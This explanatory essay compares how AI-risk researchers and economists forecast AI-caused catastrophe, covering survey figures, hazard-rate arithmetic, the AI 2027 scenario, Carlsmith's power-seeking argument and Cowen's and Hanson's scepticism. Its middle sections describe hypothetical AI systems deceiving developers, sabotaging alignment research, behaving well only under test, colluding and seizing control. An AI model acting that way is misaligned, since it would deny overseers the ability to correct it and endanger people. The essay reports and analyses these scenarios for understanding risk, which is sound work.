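# AI-risk researchers and economists on near-term AI catastrophe: why their forecasts differ and how they are tested

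## What is being forecast and what each group says

Researchers who study how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause large-scale harm disagree with economists about how likely it is to kill a large share of humanity, or to end human control over the future, within the coming years or decades. Many of these AI-risk researchers put the probability at ten percent or more. Many economists consider such an outcome remote and expect economic growth to stay close to past trends. Views vary within both groups, and part of the apparent gap between them exists because they have seldom answered the same question.

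The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the probability that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

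Coxon described what other people think could happen in a little over four years and attached no probability to it. Hubinger gave his own probability of at least 10% over ten years. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) states this minimum as a point estimate in its title, but also reports his view that current risks are low. His estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

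### Four outcomes

Forecasters in this debate work with at least four outcomes, and they differ enormously in size.

A harm event is the smallest outcome being forecast. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), defines it as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. One bad failure in a power grid or a hospital network could qualify. FRI runs most of the structured studies of this disagreement, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions the same experts and forecasters.

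FRI defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is over 800 million people at today's population.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, possibly without any deaths, but lose control over their own future for good. It is by far the hardest of the four to define. In February 2026, 59 leaders of the AI-safety field answered a question about it before the Summit on Existential Security, and they interpreted the term in several ways. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely but possibly not bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

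Extinction is the death of everyone, or near enough: some forecasting questions set the line at fewer than 5,000 survivors.

Three of the four outcomes nest inside one another. A sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, and a catastrophe caused by AI is also a harm event, so a consistent forecaster must give the more severe outcome the lower probability. Disempowerment falls outside this order because it can happen without any deaths. An extinction spread over centuries also falls outside it, because it would not meet the five-year test for a catastrophe. "Existential catastrophe" usually covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so a forecaster can give it a high probability while giving extinction alone a low one. The AI-risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, guesses that if AI systems seized control, extinction within the next 300 years would be about 25% likely.

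P(doom) is an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people define the catastrophe differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Axios reports figures of about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.99% for the AI-safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. Axios gives no date for any of them, which makes them close to useless for comparison.

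### The numbers

FRI most recently asked the LEAP panel about catastrophe in the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for conditional forecasts, which assume a particular pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. FRI says rapid progress raises the probability roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For catastrophe by 2030, the ratio is about twelve to one (1% against 0.08%).

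The same experts put the probability of a harm event by 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accuracy on short-run questions, put it at 70%, and members of the public put it at 35%. Forecasters' doubts about doom are therefore about whether a disaster would go on to kill a tenth of humanity. The panellists disagreed about this in their written reasons. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything reached that scale.

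The safety leaders are much more pessimistic than the LEAP experts. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The question didn't specify a cause, and at least one respondent assigned most of their probability to nuclear war. Most of this group clearly worries mainly about AI, but the 25% is an upper limit on their median probability that AI causes either outcome.

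AI researchers in general, most of whom do not study risk, give lower estimates. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed them since 2016, and in autumn 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. Each answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports medians of 5% or 10% and lists the results of a 2024 survey as still to come. Only one version of the question had a time limit, of a hundred years. The 2023 answers are also three years old, and the models available then were far weaker than today's.

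The highest near-term probabilities come with the loosest definition of catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a project of MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. In three rounds from September to November 2025, the specialists gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers, a procedure called the Delphi method. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm that can't be measured in deaths or money, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

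On that definition, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new precautions. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest chance, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The 12.8% figure for false information makes more sense as a forecast of damage to democracies than as a forecast of mass death. Five risks stayed above 10% with cost-effective precautions in place.

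| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI harm event: 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same | 2050 | 70% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| General public, May–June 2026 | The same | 2050 | 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |
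| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people dead within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 59 AI-safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) | Survey before the Summit on Existential Security |
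| 272 AI-risk specialists, September–November 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | 10% or more for each of 18 risks; highest 21.5% (means) | Saeri and colleagues |
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years, or none given | 5% or 10% (medians) | AI Impacts |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Nolan |

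The 272 specialists gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030, while the LEAP experts gave AI catastrophe a 1% chance by the same year, even in the rapid scenario. The two groups used different thresholds. The specialists' threshold was a million deaths, and financial losses alone could also meet it, while the LEAP threshold was over 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier tournaments, where forecasters using the stricter threshold gave between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A headline figure such as "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" is likewise barely comparable with Hubinger's 10%.

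The 18 risks also cannot be added together, because they overlap and one disaster could set off another. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9^18). MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, reports that the researchers warn against calculating such a total.

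### Putting different horizons on one scale

Ten years, 24 years and 74 years are hard to compare by eye. The usual remedy is the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the rate is the same every year and call it *h*. The chance of getting through *T* years is then (1 − *h*)^*T*, and a total probability *P* over those years corresponds to

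*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

Hubinger's forecast of 10% in a decade works out to about 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). The safety leaders' forecast of 25% by 2100, over roughly 75 years, is about 0.4% a year. Hubinger's annual rate is more than two and a half times as high, even though 10% is the smaller total. If that rate lasted until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%.

The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong. The median safety leader expects a 50% chance by 2033 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. Someone who thinks the danger arrives with AGI will put most of that 25% in the years just after it. If all of it fell within the next ten years, the rate would be 2.8% a year, well above Hubinger's floor. We therefore can't tell from the survey figures whether Hubinger or the median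 safety leader is more worried about the coming decade.

The LEAP experts gave forecasts for three dates, which allow a rough estimate of how annual risk changes over time. In the rapid scenario, their medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year up to 2050 and half that for the rest of the century. This is only an approximation, because the medians at different dates may belong to different people. The rate up to 2050 is about a fifth of Hubinger's minimum, even though the LEAP outcome is much easier to meet than the death of everyone and the scenario assumes that AI already equals the best humans by 2030. Differences in definitions and time horizons therefore do not account for the gap and, if anything, make it look smaller.

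### Where the economists' number should be

The table has no row for economists. A search found no poll that directly asked them for the probability of human extinction or of an AI catastrophe.

In a lecture in Tasmania in May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, said that economists had largely neglected extinction because their standard tools suit small changes and risks that someone can price. The lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), is a serious attempt to address this neglect and discusses at length what society should pay for safety. But for the probability of catastrophe, Leigh uses an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over the coming century.

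When economists do discuss "AI risk", they often mean risk to financial markets and the wider economy. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls prominent economists. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon published on 25 September, opens with a paragraph on the Anthropic statements and P(doom). It then turns to the risks he thinks are too important to ignore: overvalued shares, a market concentrated in a few firms, and circular financing. The largest data-centre companies look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and the worry is that a reversal would hurt the whole economy. This is a legitimate use of the word "risk", but it means that an economist who says AI risk is high or low may have no view on whether AI could kill anyone. The investment figure also suggests that the 272-specialist study sets a low financial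 bar, since $100 billion is an eighth of what those companies plan to spend in 2026.

No other evidence is a good substitute for the missing poll. LEAP's expert group includes economists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between them and the other experts in the first waves. But those waves were not about catastrophe, and FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives a single median for all experts. Economists have also forecast growth and AI capabilities in some detail, but deriving a probability of mass death from a growth forecast requires a further argument, which is itself disputed.

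Superforecasters give low probabilities, and writers on this subject often treat them as the sceptical side. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in one of its projects, the concerned experts put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But superforecasters are a different group from economists. They earn the title through accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where predicting little change is usually right. How far that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away is an open question. The two groups may also reason differently. A superforecaster might start from how rarely anything has killed a tenth of humanity, and an economist from how slowly firms adopt new technology, so both could say "under 1%" and still disagree about what would change their minds.

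### Who answers

Every number in the table also depends on who chose to answer, most clearly for the 59 safety leaders. They had come to a meeting about existential risk, and few people build a career in that field if they think the risk is negligible or AGI is a century away. The figures also cover only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. Even so, their answers varied surprisingly widely, with the middle half running from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. Their median is good evidence of what committed people in the field believe, but it should be given much less weight as evidence of the actual risk, though nobody knows how much less.

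Saeri and colleagues recruited people by invitation and through a public form, and they acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their peers. They also filtered responses by specialty, since each specialist rated only the risks in their own field. The probabilities for AI-enabled weapons, for example, came from people who work on those weapons.

AI Impacts tried harder than most to avoid selection bias. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone it could reach from the six venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Of those who answered any questions, about 95% reached the end, so few people quit at the extinction questions. The best check is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall, and activists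 eager to register their alarm cannot have produced that group's median.

The check does less to account for critics who read the questions and refused to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. If all of them would have said zero, the median would fall to what is now about the 41st percentile of the answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even this extreme case would probably not change the result much. The large majority who never opened the survey are the bigger unknown. Scientific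 American has only a guess about them, from Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, that busy senior people are the most likely to ignore such an email.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the question carefully before they write down a number, and nobody asks them to defend it. Even a perfect sample would not fix this. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the same article that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts describes the figures as rough estimates, which seems right. They show that people inside the field also worry about extinction, but they are poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

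There are two reasons to suspect bias in what company staff say. People who join a laboratory that advertises its concern about safety were probably concerned already, and Weldon mentions cynics who see why a company might talk up the power of its technology shortly before selling shares. A sales motive doesn't explain Coxon's statements well, since he resigned and accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. It explains Hubinger's little better, since he wrote in the same reply that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

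## Why many AI-risk researchers expect catastrophe soon

Most AI-risk researchers who expect a catastrophe soon make roughly the same argument. They expect AI to match human experts within years and companies to use it for AI research, which will speed up progress further. They think present training methods won't reliably give such systems the goals their developers intend, a problem called misalignment, and that competition will push companies and governments to deploy them anyway. Misaligned systems could then overpower or sideline people, and there may be no second chance to get it right. Deliberate misuse of AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, is a separate danger that would add to the total risk.

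### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has worked out the early steps in the most detail. Its best-known publication, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, combines a story about the years 2025 to 2030 with numerical forecasts. In the story, AI systems make AI software progress one and a half times as fast by early 2026 and come close to automating all coding a year later. As they take over more of the research, they produce better systems, which speed up the research further. Within about a year, this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task.

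The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

The group's dates have since moved in both directions. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to 2030 after publication. In 2026 the group's forecasts came forward again. Much of its work now concerns a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's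 median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it stood at November 2027, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gave these ranges on the assumption that developers go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
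| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's range covers 43 years, so "short timelines" describes the middle of his forecast and says little about its edges.

One of the group's methods is simple enough to do by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers today, *U* the factor that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and *d* the number of months in which *u* − 1 doubles. The time left is then

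*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a speed-up of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Those inputs give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. If AI speeds engineers up by only 4% today, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves back to spring 2030. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date moves up to November 2027. People can therefore disagree widely about how much AI helps programmers now and still end up within two years of each other. The forecast depends mostly on the exponential trend holding for another four doublings or more.

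In November the forecasts jumped again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), calculated from these estimates that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* story reaches five months later.

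The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

There is good reason to be cautious about these dates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the probability of such an acceleration below 4%, and the project has not settled why the model was wrong. The project also tried several other extrapolations, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but their agreement is only limited support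 because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. METR's work is decent evidence that one company has sped up considerably. How far the loop will run is much less certain. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

### Why the goals might be wrong

On this argument, fast progress is dangerous only if the resulting systems have the wrong goals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the standard account of how this could happen in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Developers of modern AI search through possible systems for one that scores well on behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. Many different objectives can produce good behaviour in training, and some of them would lead to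 bad behaviour elsewhere.

In *AI 2027*, alignment fails gradually. The AI first learns to say things that sound good, because training rewards that. Later versions acquire drives of their own, which the developers notice and only partly train away. Eventually the system deliberately deceives its developers and sabotages their alignment research.

Carlsmith also argues that almost any long-term goal gives a capable planner a reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with nearly everything else. He says that unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. Making an AI smarter would not necessarily correct its goal. For example, a smarter version of a program built to lose at chess would be better at losing.

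The forecast that AI will be misaligned has much less quantitative support than the timelines do. When AXRP's host asked how the team had decided that the AI in *AI 2027* would be misaligned, Lifland replied that this was probably just the team's median view going in. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The team gave the AI's specific goal in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and it had no model of alignment comparable to its models of coding speed or computing power. Lifland would like to build one, but he doubts it would be much use until someone knows how to estimate which goals a given training process produces.

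Carlsmith also sees ways this could turn out well. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might reduce the risk considerably. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release, and a system would need a fairly specific combination of long-term goals, incentives and skill to fake good behaviour successfully.

### Deployment and the lack of a second attempt

Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to be the first to release systems they have reason to distrust, and the others to follow for fear of falling behind. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a committee of company staff and government officials learns that the leading AI may be sabotaging safety research, while a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. In the ending that the authors consider more likely, the committee votes to continue. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and,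 with a good deal of luck, aligns its AI. Lifland says the authors tried to write a happy ending in which the company took much longer over alignment, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic.

In the story, the misaligned AI stays inside the company because if it escaped, it would have few chips and would risk detection. Staying also lets it train its successor to serve its own ends. People hand it more and more decisions because it makes them better than they do, and it spreads through the company and then the government. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs human workers, it releases a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone.

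Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%. He argues that such a system would need very few of its resources to keep people alive, and that it might care about them slightly. The authors are more confident that humans would lose control of AI than that deaths would follow.

People often argue that superior intelligence brings control by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also didn't design humans, whereas people will shape many features of the AI systems they build.

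The dates in the story illustrate the claim about a second attempt. Humans lose control around the end of 2027, but life seems fine for most people until 2030, so they see no disaster early enough to act on it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about "warning shots", smaller failures that frighten people into acting. He also points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, until open resistance was worth the risk.

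*AI 2027* gives one company a clear lead, which makes the takeover easier. Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely. One misaligned system would then control less of the world's computing power, and rival systems might help detect it. But if all the systems were misaligned, he thinks they could probably cooperate.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith turned the argument into a number by splitting it into six steps and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true. For the period up to 2070, he multiplied

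65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

The table below shows how the product shrinks at each step. The last two columns are illustrations, not anyone's forecast.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
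| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 60% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 25% | 65% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 45% | 85% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 70% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 90% | 98% |
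| **Overall** | **5.1%** | | **0.8%** | **32%** |

The figures in the lower example are at most 20 percentage points below Carlsmith's, and those in the higher one are at most 30 points above, yet the two results differ by a factor of about 40. His own sensitivity tests gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, which he gave as a reason not to put much weight on it.

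Someone can also reach about 10% by this multiplication without being unusually pessimistic about alignment. A person who thinks recent progress has more or less settled that companies can and will build such systems would set the first two steps to 100%. With Carlsmith's original figures for the other four, the product is 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022.

Critics within the camp think the method pushes estimates down. Yudkowsky calls the problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. Forecasters also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then warnings and safeguards have failed, and a forecaster who still pictures today's world will give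 the next step too low a probability. The catastrophe could also arrive by a route that the steps leave out. Carlsmith accepts this last point. He calls the probability he gets by multiplying the steps a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes.

Carlsmith tried to check for the other biases by cutting the argument down to three steps, which again gave about 5%. He concedes that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A shorter argument can also hide how many separate things must go wrong. Carlsmith mentions that his estimate might be too high, since very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for worrying about it. Splitting the argument into steps is more useful for finding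 where people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

### What current models can show

The strongest evidence from 2026 supports the claim about acceleration. The evidence that current models are close to a takeover is much weaker, and auditors who take the danger seriously agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios reports that they would still need much better long-term planning, concealment, evasion of oversight and resistance to shutdown.

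AI-risk researchers can accept all this because their forecast concerns systems that do not exist yet. They also have a reason to discount reassuring tests, since a system could behave well whenever it recognised one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts Carlsmith's premises, includes the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment.

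The reply is fair, but it makes the forecast rely more on the theoretical argument. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both behave well in a test, good behaviour is little evidence either way. Bad behaviour is more informative because it shows that training has failed to remove it. But a model that misbehaves in an experiment meets at most part of Carlsmith's third step. The misbehaviour does not show that the model could evade correction outside the laboratory, let alone disempower anyone.

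Testimony from people who work at AI companies has similar limits. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Coxon can report what colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic think. But he considers some of the other claims speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and he dismisses the idea that humanity might not survive the next five years.

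### From ten percent to near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold the most pessimistic position, but their claim is conditional. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". That wording is more cautious than the book's title and gives no date. To get a near-term probability, one has to multiply the probability of that outcome by the chance that somebody builds such a system soon. A person who is 95% sure of the conditional claim but gives superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving within ten years should put extinction by that route at 9.5% over the decade, close to Hubinger's floor.

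Soares describes the view that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction as "slightly weaker" than his own, which understates the difference. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of survival, so they must think that alignment will probably succeed or that failures will stay correctable. They may agree with Soares on the timing of AI and still disagree with him about most of the later steps.

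The AI Futures Project's short timeline depends mainly on the acceleration at Anthropic being real and continuing without anyone deliberately slowing it much. The danger depends on a separate judgement about alignment, and Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

Other researchers expect similarly fast progress but worry about more than alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Aligned AI could still help a small group seize power, and rapid research could produce new weapons faster than institutions can adapt, so they reject the common view that everything depends on alignment. Carlsmith's product doesn't include these dangers, so a person could think alignment will probably go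 well and still consider the total risk high.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects his view that several basic debates will stay open until it is too late to change course. He says what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths could come later, so his estimate does not imply a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

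The estimates nearer 10% also cover different periods. Hubinger's is for the next decade, while Carlsmith's revised estimate of over 10% runs to 2070. A 10% risk spread evenly over the 48 years from 2022 is about 0.22% a year, roughly a fifth of the annual rate that Hubinger's minimum implies. Carlsmith is worried about a catastrophe that many people alive today could live to see, but his figure is not a forecast of one within a few years.

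### An outsider's assessment

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist with no background in AI safety, was sceptical when he first considered the argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), he writes that climate change had long worried him more than AI. He looked at the question again after agreeing to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected.

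Gowers debated Yudkowsky for three hours in January 2025, but the recording was never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his old objections in what he calls the first layer of the debate, because they occur to almost everyone at the start and have well-known answers. Carlsmith's definitions provide one answer to the point about wants. His argument requires a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective, but the system does not have to feel desire.

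Gowers's reaction is a useful test of the argument because he can follow a long argument and had no prior commitment to this one. He found that his quick reasons for dismissing it failed. He did not arrive at a probability, and he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His reading came largely from people who believe the danger is serious, including a paper by Andrew Critch and Tsimerman that classifies ways AI might kill everyone.

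Soares calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The result is the same whether the probability falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so someone much less worried than Soares could accept this reason for supporting the research.

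## Why many economists put the probability low

There is no poll of economists to draw on, so this section relies on individuals who have argued publicly for a low probability. Few of them base their case on doubts about the technology. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, probably the best known, says he is about as optimistic about what AI models will be able to do as the people who work on them. But he expects the world around those models to change slowly, and he distrusts long chains of reasoning that end in disaster.

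### Slow adoption

Cowen points out in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster, but not nearly as fast as its capabilities improve, because other inputs hold it back. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Government and other sectors that improve slowly also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly.

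He adds an argument from the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a team's productivity depends on its weakest member. Once AI does most of a job better than people do, the weakest member is human, so making the AI more capable does little to raise the team's productivity.

Cowen therefore guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He gives much the same figure in a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), where he expects AI to raise growth from 2% to only about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, expects an even smaller gain over ten years because he thinks only a small share of tasks will be profitable to automate with AI.

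Slow adoption would lower the risk if people handed factories, armies and power grids to AI over decades and could watch how it behaved at each stage. AI-risk researchers reply that the dangerous stage comes before AI is widely adopted. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned system develops inside a single company that uses AI to do AI research. A drug regulator could delay AI's medical benefits for ten years without slowing that research. The O-ring argument also assumes that people still do part of the work, but a company that could automate every step would have no human weak link left. Cowen's evidence is good on how long hospitals and universities take to change, but much weaker on how long a laboratory with strong incentives to automate itself would take.

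### Owners, courts and competitors

Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, has been arguing about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky since 2008. In 2023 he listed what would have to go wrong before a single AI could overpower everyone else. The AI would have to find a way to improve itself that works for many kinds of task and keeps working over many rounds, even though most innovations are small and rivals soon copy them. Its owners would have to fail to notice, even though they test their products and have money at stake. Its goals would then have to become very different from the ones that made it useful. Hanson thinks this combination is very unlikely.

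Hanson expects many AI systems to compete, with law and property restraining them roughly as they restrain people and companies now. An AI with superhuman powers of persuasion would face rival persuaders, and people could ask other teams of humans and AIs whom to believe. But if the wealth of AIs and their owners outgrew everyone else's, a fairly sudden shift to an AI-dominated economy could leave most people behind, and he considers that likely enough to be worth planning for. He also expects distant descendants of any kind to have values we would find strange, and he doesn't treat artificial ones as a special case. He therefore wouldn't count some of what AI-risk researchers call permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe.

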